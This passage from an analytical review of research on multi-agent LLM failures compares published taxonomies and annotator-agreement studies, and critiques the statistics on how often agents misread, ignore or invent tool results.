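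That is plausible, but the method exaggerates it. A recovery failure is defined as a failure to repair an error or preserve the better-supported answer, so a debate that ends in a wrong answer almost has to qualify. The prompts also differed between the two groups. The prompt for failed debates suggested labels such as "premature consensus" and "failed recovery", and both ranked near the top. For correct debates, the model listed any errors it could support with a quotation. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that this open prompt picked up minor communication problems that the other one missed. If it did the same for minor evidence errors, the similar rates of 39% and 38% could hide a real difference in serious ones.

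The narrower labels are more useful than the six categories for counting grounding errors. At least six labels, spread across three categories, can include such errors.

| Label | Category | Failed debates | Closest kind of grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption or guessing | Reasoning | 764 (23.8%) | Invention |
| Evidence retrieval or mapping failure | Tools and evidence | 715 (22.3%) | Partly misreading |
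| Weak, fabricated or unsupported grounding | Tools and evidence | 567 (17.7%) | Invention |
| Corrective signal ignored | Recovery | 494 (15.4%) | Ignored observation |
| Result ignored or not shared | Tools and evidence | 300 (9.3%) | Ignored observation |
| Tool output or evidence misread | Tools and evidence | 14 (0.4%) | Misreading |

A debate can appear in several rows, so the counts give only a range for how many debates have either of two labels. The two labels closest to invention cover at least 764 debates, if every debate with the rarer label also has the more common one, and at most 764 + 567 = 1,331, if no debate has both. This is between 24% and 41% of failures. The two labels closest to ignored observations cover between 15% and 25%. Both ranges are generous, since "weak" evidence needn't be invented and a "corrective signal" may just be another agent's argument.

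The figure of 14 misreadings in 3,211 failures is almost certainly too low. The label "Evidence retrieval or mapping failure" includes cases where the agents found the right passage but attached it to the wrong person, relation or question, which most people would call misreading. The labelling process lowered the count further. A language model first assigned each described error to a broad category, so an error placed under reasoning could no longer be labelled a misreading. The final label was then chosen from the short description and its supporting evidence, without the full run. Many of the debates also gave the agents no documents or tools, so they could misread only each other's messages.

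Ignored tool results and premature consensus also tend to occur together. Once a debate had reached premature consensus, the agents later ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.8 times the rate in debates that had reached the same round without it. Of the debates in which agents ignored a tool result, 70.7% later reached premature consensus, 1.4 times the comparable rate. Pitre and colleagues don't claim that either causes the other. Still, a taxonomy that records only the consensus failure will miss many tool results that the agents ignored.

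### Grounding as a stage of collaboration

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave grounding a category of its own. They built 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and timetables, most of which a single model can solve when it sees everything. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the model, so that neither half was enough, and let the copies exchange messages. The collaboration tax is the resulting loss:

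tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair.

Across 11 models, with 50 attempts at each puzzle, the pairs lost on average 28% of the score that one agent achieved alone.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 700 free-form descriptions of what went wrong in failed conversations. Software grouped these by wording into 16 themes, and the researchers assigned each theme to one of four stages.

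| Stage | What the agents should do | Descriptions of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Make only claims that they can trace to information one of them has stated | 280 (40%) |
| Querying | Ask the partner for specific missing facts | 81 (12%) |
| Integration | Write down the combined facts from both halves before deciding | 234 (33%) |
| Re-derivation | Have the receiving agent rework the answer before accepting it | 105 (15%) |

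The 40% includes more than invented facts. The seven grounding themes include stating wrong counts and incomplete information, assuming that a decoding was right, and failing to confirm a weight. Some of these are misreadings, and others are missing checks that led to a false claim. Because each theme was assigned as a whole to one stage, every description in a grounding theme counts as a grounding error, even if it would fit better elsewhere.

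An example from Sun and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell invention from misreading. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 share a street map on which only the second agent can see walls. That agent lists walls at six positions where none exist. All six are real walls with row and column swapped (the wall at (3,1) becomes (1,3)), so the agent misread its map, although Sun and colleagues call the walls fabricated. The first agent corrects some coordinates but doesn't question the walls, and they affect the agreed route. Its trust in the false report wasn't a grounding error, because its partner really had reported those walls. A count of grounding errors would therefore include only one error, even though both agents went wrong.

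A separate LLM judge checked each stage of every conversation. Successful pairs were almost always grounded, while a substantial fraction of failed pairs made at least one ungrounded claim. In the debates, by contrast, evidence errors were equally common in successes and failures. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. One false claim about a wall can ruin a route through a maze, whereas in a debate the other agents may know the answer and outvote the one that got its evidence wrong.

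Sun and colleagues go further and call grounding a necessary condition, because they think no later stage can repair an invented value. That seems too strong, since a partner who asked about the walls or reworked the route against the original map could have caught the mistake. The labels also don't isolate grounding as a cause, because at least two of the four stages went wrong in 67% of failed conversations, and grounding failures overlapped heavily with failures of integration and re-derivation.

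The researchers also tested the stages by adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. The grounding instruction told agents to cite a source for every quantity, either their own view or a numbered message from the partner, and to keep unsourced values out of the final answer. Together, the four instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. Without the grounding instruction the figure was 28%, and without the re-derivation instruction it was 10%. On puzzles about relations, such as family trees, recovery fell from 41% to −2% without the grounding instruction, while on spatial puzzles the prompts did slightly better without it. Of these differences, only the overall drop without the re-derivation instruction is clearly larger than the uncertainty, since the interval for that version ends at about 23%. The intervals with and without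 the grounding instruction are wide and overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish how much that instruction contributes.

A further control suggests that most of the loss comes from communication between agents. When a single agent received both partial views and had to merge them, it kept 93–99% of the score it achieved with the complete puzzle. The models could evidently read and combine the views, and 80–86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to do so by talking.

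### Does design matter more than the model?

MAST's focus on design would be easier to justify if improving the design helped more than improving the model. Cemri and colleagues tested two design changes to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, keeping the model the same. Clearer role instructions, which let only senior agents close a discussion, raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The other change, a workflow that sent work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' points had been addressed, raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%.

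These figures correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of the 32 tasks. Assuming that each version attempted every task once and, in the most favourable case, that no task solved by the original version was lost, the improvements are gains of three and five tasks. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result as one-sided as five gains and no losses would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For three gains and no losses, it would be 25%. The improvements are encouraging, but even the larger one could be luck, and the better design still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks.

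Even a well-established gain would show only that design matters, not that it matters more than the model. Showing that would require changing both and comparing the effects on the same tasks. The puzzle experiments come closer to this, and the model made a large difference in them. Under the same conversation rules, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. On the constraint puzzles, which include the timetables, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents even did better than one agent alone. Design mattered too, since the prompt changes recovered 38% of the average loss.

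The effect also depends on which part of the design changes. Pitre and colleagues compared debates that used the same questions and differed in only one respect. Going from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures. Adding a supervising agent made the groups switch answers less often but didn't change the overall failure rate, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The evidence-use labels can't show this benefit because they record how agents handle evidence, and a wrong guess by an agent with no documents is labeled a reasoning failure.

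## How often do agents invent or misread tool results?

Barke and colleagues traced 31% of 170 failed runs to a misread tool result and another 10% to information that the agent invented or left out. These are shares of failures, so the rate over all runs is much lower. In the one setting where the number of attempted tasks is known, the two causes together account for failures in about 8% of attempts. Two other hand-labelled datasets use different denominators, so neither can be used to check the combined figure of 41%. Deshpande and colleagues count every error in successful and failed runs, while Liu and colleagues count only one responsible step for each wrong answer. Comparing the three datasets shows how much the answer depends on the counting rule.

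### One cause for each failed run

The 170 runs come from four sources. The T-shirt run comes from τ-bench, a simulated online shop in which a language model plays the customer. Barke and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, once on 115 of the shop's tasks and kept the 39 failures. Another 42 runs come from Flash, a group of agents that works through a troubleshooting guide when a cloud service has an incident. The next 44 are randomly chosen failures of Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, open files and run code. The last 45 come from earlier datasets, five from each of nine task domains, seven of which are in the MAST data.

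The nine categories come from the shop, incident and Magentic-One runs. The table shows how the critical failures divide among the categories. Its last column comes from converting the published percentages back into run counts and adding them up.

| Category | Meaning | Online shop (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and files (44) | Earlier datasets (45) | All 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
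| Misinterpretation of tool output | Reasons wrongly about a result that it or another agent received | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | Skips required steps or takes unplanned ones | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| Under-specified user intent | Lacks information it needs at that point | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Invention of new information | Adds, removes or alters information without support in any input or result | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 10.0% |
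| Intent–plan misalignment | Misunderstands the user's goal and makes the wrong plan | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Guardrails triggered | Runs into a safety policy or an access restriction | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| System failure | Cannot reach a tool because of a connection problem | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Intent not supported | Has no tool for the requested action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
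| Invalid invocation | Makes a malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

In runs, the two categories closest to grounding errors come to

misinterpretation: 8 + 14 + 15 + 15 = 52,

invention: 1 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 17,

or 69 of 170 runs (41%). The percentages for the earlier datasets add up to only 97.7%, so one of those 45 runs seems to be missing from the breakdown. Readers may also come across a smaller version of the dataset. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe it as having 115 failed runs.

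The 170 runs aren't a random sample of agent failures, because the researchers chose the sources and decided how many runs to take from most of them. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% would be about 33% to 48%. The combined share is 23% in the online shop runs, 43% in both the incident runs and the web-and-file runs, and 51% in the earlier datasets. Weighting the four sources equally lowers the overall figure only to 40%, but a different choice of sources could change it much more.

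The invention shares look especially uneven, at 2.6% in the shop and 17.8% in the earlier datasets, but these represent only one run and eight runs. In a comparison of just these two sources, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. However, they are the most extreme of six possible pairs, which makes such a gap less surprising. The spread in misinterpretation, from 20.5% to 34.1%, could easily be due to chance.

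The shop's combined share is low partly because many of its failures had little to do with reading results. In 13 of its 39 failures, the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. If we exclude the four categories in which the main obstacle was missing information from the user, a missing tool, a restriction or a broken connection, grounding errors account for 69 of the remaining 124 failures (56%). The shop's share rises to 39%, and the other three sources range from 55% to 64%. This adjustment is rough, since an agent that lacks information can often ask for it.

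### From failures to attempts

The online shop is the only source that lets us calculate how often these errors occur across all attempts, rather than only among failures. GPT-4o failed 8 of 115 tasks by misreading a result and 1 by inventing or omitting something, a combined rate of 7.8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 14%). This is for one older model in one simulated shop, and better models may well make these errors less often.

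It is also a lower bound on how often the agent made grounding errors, because it leaves out successful runs and all but the critical failure in each failed run. The annotators marked 52 failures in the shop runs, 55 in the incident runs and 295 in the 44 web-and-file runs, or almost seven per run. The published shares for the web-and-file runs therefore cover only 15% of the failures marked in them.

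### What "invention" and "misinterpretation" include

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, a page presenting the work, explains invention as hallucination and describes it as altering facts without support in the record. The definition used for the labels also covers unjustified omissions, so an agent that left a delivery fee out of a quoted total could receive the same label as one that made up the fee.

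In one of the web-and-file runs, the agent clearly invented a result. The coordinating agent assumed that a PDF had downloaded, although it hadn't, and based its plan on the missing file. The published shares don't separate cases like this from omissions, so at most 17 of the 170 critical failures carry the invention label because the agent fabricated something.

The omissions matter less for measuring grounding errors in general, because leaving out a relevant result often means ignoring an observation, which is also a grounding error. The combined 41% is therefore easier to interpret than the 10% for invention alone. Misinterpretation is a larger source of uncertainty, because the annotators' checklist for it also includes errors of computation and logic. In some of the 52 cases, the agent may have read every value correctly and then compared or added the values wrongly.

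The 45 runs from earlier datasets, 35 of them from the MAST data, also show how much the choice of taxonomy matters. Barke and colleagues attribute 51% of the 45 failures to misinterpretation or invention. In MAST's own labelling, the four modes closest to grounding errors make up only 27% of the labels. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of runs and the other a share of labels. Still, misreading and invention are bound to be less prominent under a taxonomy that, like MAST, has no categories for them.

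Barke and colleagues also had their software label 1,022 MAST runs. Failures to follow a plan were the most common category, while misinterpretation was prominent only in some systems. Automatic labels are less reliable than human ones, so the ranking from the hand-labelled runs still stands, but misinterpretation may not be the most common failure everywhere.

### Every error in 148 runs

Deshpande and colleagues had annotators go through each model call and tool call in order and mark every error, rather than look for a single cause. In most of the runs, the agent answers questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that often requires web searches. In the rest, it tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The taxonomy is a tree with three main branches and 20 named categories, plus a place for errors specific to one domain.

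| Branch | Group | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucinations | Language-only; tool-related |
| | Information processing | Poor information retrieval; tool output misinterpretation |
| | Decision making | Incorrect problem identification; tool selection errors |
| | Output generation | Formatting errors; instruction non-compliance |
| System execution | Configuration | Tool definition issues; environment setup errors |
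| | API issues | Rate limiting; authentication errors; service errors; resource not found |
| | Resource management | Resource exhaustion; timeouts |
| Planning and coordination | Context management | Context handling failures; resource abuse |
| | Task management | Goal deviation; task orchestration |

Misreading fits fairly clearly under tool output misinterpretation, which covers agents that make assumptions about a result or use it in the wrong context. Ignored observations fit best under context handling failures, which include forgetting important information, although that category also covers cases where the context window is full.

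Inventions are split between two kinds of hallucination, tool-related and language-only. The tool-related kind also includes false beliefs about what a tool can do. The language-only kind is meant for false general statements, but the example in the instructions for LLM judges is an agent that gives a wind speed for Paris without looking it up. The example is classed as a hallucination because the agent didn't verify the number, and the instructions don't specify whether the number was wrong. On that reading, the language-only kind includes inventions that happen to be true, and a count of inventions has to draw on both kinds.

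Deshpande and colleagues chart the size of each error category, but their text gives only one combined figure: formatting errors and instruction non-compliance make up 42% of all errors. Language-only hallucination, tool-related hallucination and tool output misinterpretation must therefore total less than 58%. Their share could be much lower, because the remaining errors also include poor searches, repeated tool calls, abandoned goals and other mistakes.

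Madvil and colleagues describe one of these runs in detail. The agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video but eventually invented them. The annotators marked four errors: a poor search, excessive repetition of tool calls, a badly formed call and the hallucinated answer. Hallucination therefore makes up 25% of the errors in a run whose final answer was fabricated. With one label per run, it would be either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the annotator thought the run was already unrecoverable when the search failed.

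Counting every error also gives minor mistakes the same weight as serious ones. The annotators rated each error's impact, and about 44% of the formatting and non-compliance errors, or around 155, had a low impact. Hallucinations tended to affect the agent's behaviour more, so their share would probably rise if the count included only errors of medium or high impact.

Even the comparison between the two kinds of task depends on the denominator. The detailed statistics below have slightly different totals from the headline ones.

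| Task | Runs | Spans | Errors | Errors per run | Errors per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA questions | 118 | 977 | 579 | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench bugs | 31 | 1,010 | 256 | 8.3 | 0.25 |

The agent fixing software made many more errors per run than the agents answering questions, but fewer than half as many per span, because its runs were about four times as long. Someone choosing between agents would want the per-run figure if each run is a finished job, and the per-span figure to know how likely an agent is to go wrong at a given moment.

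None of these figures measures how often agents make these errors in ordinary use. Deshpande and colleagues wrote the prompts for the software runs partly to bring out errors. They also told LLM judges to mark only the first instance of an error (or the last, for excessive tool calls). If the human annotators followed the same rule, an agent that misread the same table five times would add only one error to the total.

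### One step behind each wrong answer

Liu and colleagues call any run with a wrong final answer hallucinated, so their 443 hallucinated runs can include ones that failed because of an ordinary arithmetic slip. Each run gets one label, for its decisive error. The next table gives the full distribution. Its last column, which isn't part of the original labels, compares the definitions with the kinds of grounding error.

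| Category | Subcategory | Runs | Share of 443 | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (67) | Introduces nonexistent or misleading facts | 37 | 8.4% | Invention |
| | Sets subgoals that don't fit the task | 30 | 6.8% | Planning error |
| Retrieval (82) | Writes an inaccurate search query | 18 | 4.1% | Search error |
| | Retrieves factually incorrect material | 18 | 4.1% | Search error |
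| | Misrepresents the material in a summary | 46 | 10.4% | Misreading |
| Reasoning (118) | Draws a wrong factual inference from the context | 18 | 4.1% | Partly misreading |
| | Reasons or calculates wrongly in science | 37 | 8.4% | Reasoning slip |
| | Reasons or calculates wrongly in mathematics | 45 | 10.2% | Reasoning slip |
| | Reasons wrongly in a general task | 18 | 4.1% | Unclear |
| Human interaction (73) | Relies on an incorrect message from the user | 73 | 16.5% | Usually not a grounding error |
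| Tool use (103) | Omits a required tool call | 32 | 7.2% | Skipped step |
| | Gives a tool incorrect arguments | 36 | 8.1% | Clerical error or invention |
| | Makes an unnecessary tool call | 23 | 5.2% | Planning error |
| | Makes simultaneous calls that conflict | 12 | 2.7% | Planning error |

The categories that most clearly match invention and misreading are made-up facts (37 runs) and distorted summaries (46), which together account for 83 of the 443 labeled runs, or 19%. Adding wrong factual inferences brings the total to 101 (23%). Adding general reasoning errors and incorrect arguments, some of which are probably grounding errors, brings it to 155 (35%). The estimate can therefore range from about a fifth to about a third, depending on which categories are counted.

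The 73 human-interaction cases count as hallucinated even if the agent only relied faithfully on a user's mistake, which isn't a grounding error.

Liu and colleagues report their percentages out of all 693 runs, which makes every category look smaller. They also list the 46 distorted summaries as 4.6% of the dataset, when the correct figure is 6.6%.

The shares don't measure how common each error is in practice, whichever denominator we use, because Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the categories. They did this to cover many kinds of error, which is sensible in a test of diagnostic tools. The shares also depend on the choice of questions. Of the 693 runs, 116 use questions from mathematics collections and 164 test function calling, where the agent must choose tools and fill in their arguments. More mathematics questions would presumably have produced more mathematical errors.

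The filters change the mixture further. Liu and colleagues first removed runs that ended without a proper answer, for example because the agent reached a turn limit or lacked permission to use a tool. They then removed runs with only one or two steps, and finally those on which four language models agreed.

The last filter can distort how common each type of error appears. Suppose a collection has 100 inventions and 100 misreadings, and the four models agree on 60 of the inventions but only 20 of the misreadings. The filter removes those cases, leaving 40 inventions and 80 misreadings. Misreading now looks twice as common as invention, although the agents made both errors equally often. The real bias could go in either direction, depending on which errors were easier for the four models to diagnose.

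### The three counts side by side

| | Barke and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 170 failed runs | 148 successful and failed runs | 443 runs with a wrong answer |
| What they count | The first error from which the agent doesn't recover | Every error the annotators mark | The earliest step whose correction would give the right answer |
| Denominator | 170 critical failures | 841 errors | 443 decisive errors |
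| Closest to misreading | Misinterpretation of tool output: 52 (31%) | Tool output misinterpretation | Distorted summaries and wrong factual inferences: 64 (14%) |
| Closest to invention | Invention of new information: 17 (10%) | Language-only and tool-related hallucination | Made-up facts: 37 (8%) |
| Both together | 69 (41%) | Less than 58% | 101 (23%), or 19–35% with other choices |
| Main source of distortion | Choice of sources; broad definitions | Minor errors count fully; prompts meant to elicit errors | Balanced categories; removal of easily diagnosed runs |

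The 41% and the 23% come from different kinds of tasks and different definitions of misreading, so they don't conflict or show that one group of agents reads tool results more carefully than the other. Liu and colleagues include many questions that agents can fail through bad mathematics or science without misreading anything. In the tasks Barke and colleagues study, nearly every decision depends on a tool result, and their misinterpretation category includes some faulty calculations that Liu and colleagues would label reasoning errors.

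The count by Barke and colleagues is the most useful of the three for estimating how often grounding errors make a run fail. They didn't balance the categories, and for the online shop they kept all the failures from a known number of attempts. The count by Deshpande and colleagues is better for estimating how many errors of any kind agents make, because it includes successful runs and errors that did no lasting damage.

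### Taxonomies without a separate rate

Some taxonomies include a category for misreading but don't yield a comparable rate. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, files, business records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome.

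For example, a customer might ask to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest alternative. The agent has to retrieve the customer's profile, list the reservations, find the cheapest flight and change the booking. Song and colleagues divide the last step into deciding whether the airline's rules permit the change and making it. This shows whether the agent misunderstood the rules or mishandled the booking tool, which a single label such as "wrong booking" would hide.

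They distinguish six failure modes:

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | State-space navigation failure | Doesn't find all the information it needs |
| | State awareness failure | Is mistaken about where it is in the environment |
| Exploitation | Tool output processing failure | Compares, ranks or calculates wrongly with information from tools |
| | Domain rule violation | Takes a forbidden action or refuses a permitted one |
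| | User instruction following failure | Doesn't do what the user specifically asked |
| Resource exhaustion | Resource exhaustion | Runs out of turns or text before finishing |

Exploration failures accounted for 30% of failures with GPT-4.1, 27% with GPT-4.1 mini and 29% with o3. The other 70–73% are divided among four modes, including tool output processing, and there is no category for invented tool results. A count of grounding errors can't leave out exploration failures, because a mistaken belief about the current folder could also be a grounding error if an earlier result had shown the right one.

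Song and colleagues looked for ways to change the environment without changing the agent, so they grouped errors by the change that might prevent them. For example, if agents often rank flights wrongly, the booking system can return them already ranked. Together, their changes raised average success rates by 6.7–12.5% across the tested models. Those figures combine several changes, so they don't show how many misreadings the calculation tools prevented.

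*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by whether they occur in the agent's reasoning, its control of the run or its actions.

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context | Uses irrelevant, invalid or misleading information |
| | Instruction unfollowing | Departs from its instructions |
| | Insufficient context | Lacks essential information in its input |
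| | Context miss | Overlooks relevant information from earlier in the run |
| Control flow | Termination miss | Continues after finishing the task |
| | Premature termination | Stops before finishing the task |
| | Step loop | Repeats steps without a good reason |
| Action | Action mismatch | Acts against its own reasoning |
| | Invocation issue | Calls a tool incorrectly |
| | Execution failure | Meets a runtime error while carrying out an action |

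This scheme distinguishes between a result that was missing from the model's input (insufficient context) and one that the model overlooked (context miss). Only a context miss is close to an ignored observation. Invention is harder to classify. A false claim of progress can count as an action mismatch, because the prompt for detecting mismatches lists "hallucinated progress". An invented product detail might count as wrong context, or might not fit any category well.

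To test their diagnostic software, Bi and colleagues built a dataset by inserting faults that made successful runs fail. Because they chose which faults to insert, the mix of labels doesn't measure how often agents make such errors on their own.

*ToolMATH* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run. "Observation omission" applies when an agent writes at least two thoughts in a row without taking in a tool result that should have come between them. "Thought error" covers invented tool results, contradictions of real ones, and ordinary faulty reasoning. "Tool hallucination" covers only calls to tools that don't exist.

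### The T-shirt miscount under each scheme

The published definitions suggest the following labels for the T-shirt miscount, which came after the agent skipped an identity check. Only the first row is based on the researchers' own account of the run.

| Scheme | Likely label for the miscount | Effect on that scheme's count |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | Misinterpretation of tool output | The whole run counts as one misreading |
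| Deshpande and colleagues | Tool output misinterpretation | One of two errors, alongside the skipped identity check |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning, or a distorted summary | One reasoning error or one misreading, if the run survives the filters |
| Song and colleagues | Tool output processing failure | None if the skipped identity check counts as the first failed subtask |
| Bi and colleagues | Context miss, if the agent overlooked the availability markers | One overlooked observation |
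| *ToolMATH* | Thought error | One error in a category that also includes inventions |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but a count of misreadings may or may not go up by one. The label also depends on facts that may be missing from the record. If the agent overlooked the markers, it ignored part of an observation. If it took an unavailable shirt for an available one, it misread the observation. If it identified every available shirt correctly but added them up wrongly, it made a reasoning error.

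Using another group's taxonomy doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) say in *AgentAtlas* that they adopt the nine categories of Barke and colleagues with minor changes in terminology. Their list includes "observation failure" for misread tool output, which fits the miscount. But it also has categories for looping, trusting malicious content and contaminated memory that the original lacks, and it has none for invention. Results reported under the two sets of nine labels therefore can't be added together.

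A stricter definition of misreading could greatly lower a published rate. If a third of the 52 misinterpretations found by Barke and colleagues were errors of counting or comparison, classing those as reasoning slips would put misreading at about 20% of failed runs instead of 31%. Finding the actual proportion would require checking, in each of the 52 runs, whether the agent had the right values before it drew the wrong conclusion.

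## How far do human annotators agree?

Trained annotators using the same taxonomy nearly always agree on whether a run failed and usually agree on what kind of error caused the failure. They agree less on the exact step where the error occurred, and on very long runs two annotators choose the same step less than half the time. Few studies measure agreement on grounding errors in particular, and the most direct test found it to be modest.

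### Two high kappas

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 for MAST. Three annotators separately labelled five randomly chosen runs, discussed their disagreements, then revised the taxonomy by rewriting definitions and adding, merging or deleting failure modes. They did this three times, for 15 runs in all, and 0.88 is the average for the final rounds. The figure therefore measures agreement among three people who had already worked through earlier disagreements together. A newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less, especially as the 15 runs came from the collection used to build the taxonomy.

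Fifteen runs are also too few to test agreement on the rarer failure modes. "Ignored other agent's input", the mode closest to an ignored observation, makes up 1.9% of MAST labels. If each run received three labels, the annotators would have seen this mode about once in 45 labels, so the agreement score of 0.88 provides almost no evidence about whether people can recognise it.

The kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build MAST is a better guide to agreement on new material. However, Cemri and colleagues are inconsistent about whose agreement it measures. In the introduction they attribute the figure to their LLM judge, but in section 3.4 they attribute it to a further round of human labelling. The second account is more detailed and probably right. The researchers released 21 runs, each labelled by three experts, so if 15 of these come from the earlier rounds, the new test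 covered only about six.

Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 runs separately. The three pairs reached kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.9, and the paper gives the mean as 0.89. If chance agreement was around 20%, as the category shares suggest, a kappa of 0.89 means a typical pair disagreed on about three runs. Three more disagreements would lower kappa to about 0.75.

Each label consists of a critical step and a category, but there is only one set of kappas, so it is unclear whether these annotators agreed on the step, the category or both. If the kappas measure agreement on the step, the cloud-incident runs would have been easy, because half of them have three steps or fewer, while the median online-shop run has 36. The 30 runs also came from the three sources that shaped the taxonomy. There is no separate agreement figure for the 45 runs from earlier datasets, where misreading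 and invention were most common.

### Whether, what and where

Before any discussion, Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run contained a hallucination, in 81.9% on the category and in 77.9% on the responsible step. Agreement on the step was lowest for general-assistant questions (69.2%) and highest for tool use (85.4%).

The 98.9% agreement is high partly because annotators only had to compare the agent's answer with the known correct one. Without an answer key, annotators can disagree even about whether the agent succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators used a rubric and screenshots to judge whether computer-operating agents had completed their tasks.

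In other studies, annotators looked for the step that caused a failure. *CUADebug* (2026) also covers agents that operate a computer, and *TrajAudit* (2026) covers coding agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators named both the step and the agent or role at fault. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has one set of simulated customer-service runs and another of longer runs with more code. In the table, percentages are raw agreement, κ is kappa, and α is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

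| Study | Whether the run failed | Kind of error | Agent or role at fault | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 89.2–98.6% (κ 0.77–0.88) | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 98.9% | 81.9% | – | 77.9% |
| *CUADebug* | – | 94.6% | – | 85.8% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | – | – | α 0.72 | α 0.64 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | – | – | 66.1% | 40.3% |
| *TrajAudit* | – | – | – | κ 0.78 |
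| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | – | "Fair" (usually κ 0.21–0.40) | – | κ 0.91 |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, longer runs | – | "Fair" | – | κ 0.674 |

Agreement generally falls from left to right, partly because the number of possible answers grows, from two for whether a run failed to possibly dozens for which step failed. The sizes of Liu and colleagues' categories imply chance agreement of about 54% on whether a run is hallucinated and 21% on which of the five main categories applies. With an average of 7.6 steps per run, two people choosing at random would pick the same step about 13% of the time. Correcting for chance gives kappas of roughly 0.98, 0.77 and 0.75 respectively. On these estimates, people identify the step almost as reliably as the category, and both are much harder than judging whether a run is hallucinated.

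In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators agreed far more on the step where a run went wrong than on the kind of error, which reverses the usual pattern. For the longer runs, though, the researchers kept only the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators had chosen the same step, and calculated agreement on those, so the resulting figure of 0.674 leaves out the hardest cases.

In *LongRCA Bench*, only half of the pairs of labels were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Most pairs that were more than five steps apart were therefore more than 20 apart, probably because the annotators had blamed different events rather than placed the same event slightly differently. The 22 annotators had practised on 100 runs beforehand, which suggests that training alone doesn't solve the problem. Training and discussion probably help, since the highest kappas for whole taxonomies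 come from groups that refined their definitions together. But those groups also had shorter runs or fewer annotators, and they don't report how much their agreement improved.

Annotators can reasonably disagree about the T-shirt run. One who thinks the skipped identity check had already made failure inevitable will choose step 3 and label it a failure to follow instructions. One who thinks the agent could still have recovered will choose the miscount at step 7 and label it a misreading. Both notice the same two mistakes but disagree about what would have happened without them, which they can't determine from the record.

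A misleading search result raises a similar problem. *SearchAuditor* (2026) assigns the error to the step that called the tool if the call itself was wrong, and otherwise to the first step that misread or misused the result. This rule makes labels more consistent, but annotators still have to decide whether the call was wrong. In *TrajAudit*, the annotators also wrote a corrected version of the chosen step and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, the label has support beyond a second person's opinion, although another correction might have worked too.

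*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats some disagreement as legitimate. Annotators label each step as failure-inducing or not, and the dataset keeps all their labels, so users can tell the steps that every annotator marked as failure-inducing from those that only some did. This seems better for long runs, where forcing a consensus would hide how uncertain the attribution is.

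### Agreement on grounding

Sun and colleagues measured agreement on the question closest to grounding errors. Four experts read 100 puzzle conversations, half of them failures, without knowing the model, the score or the LLM judge's labels. For each conversation, they decided whether all its claims were grounded and whether the agents had completed each of the other three stages. Sun and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

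| What the experts judged | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Every claim can be traced to information one of the agents stated | 0.398 |
| An agent asked its partner for a specific fact | 0.650 |
| The agents wrote down the combined facts before deciding | 0.694 |
| The receiving agent reworked the answer | 0.567 |

Grounding had the lowest agreement of the four, both overall and for five of the six pairs of experts. If each expert had judged about half of the 100 conversations ungrounded, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that a typical pair disagreed on about 30 of them. The experts shared a guideline with worked examples and a list of borderline cases, so vague instructions probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

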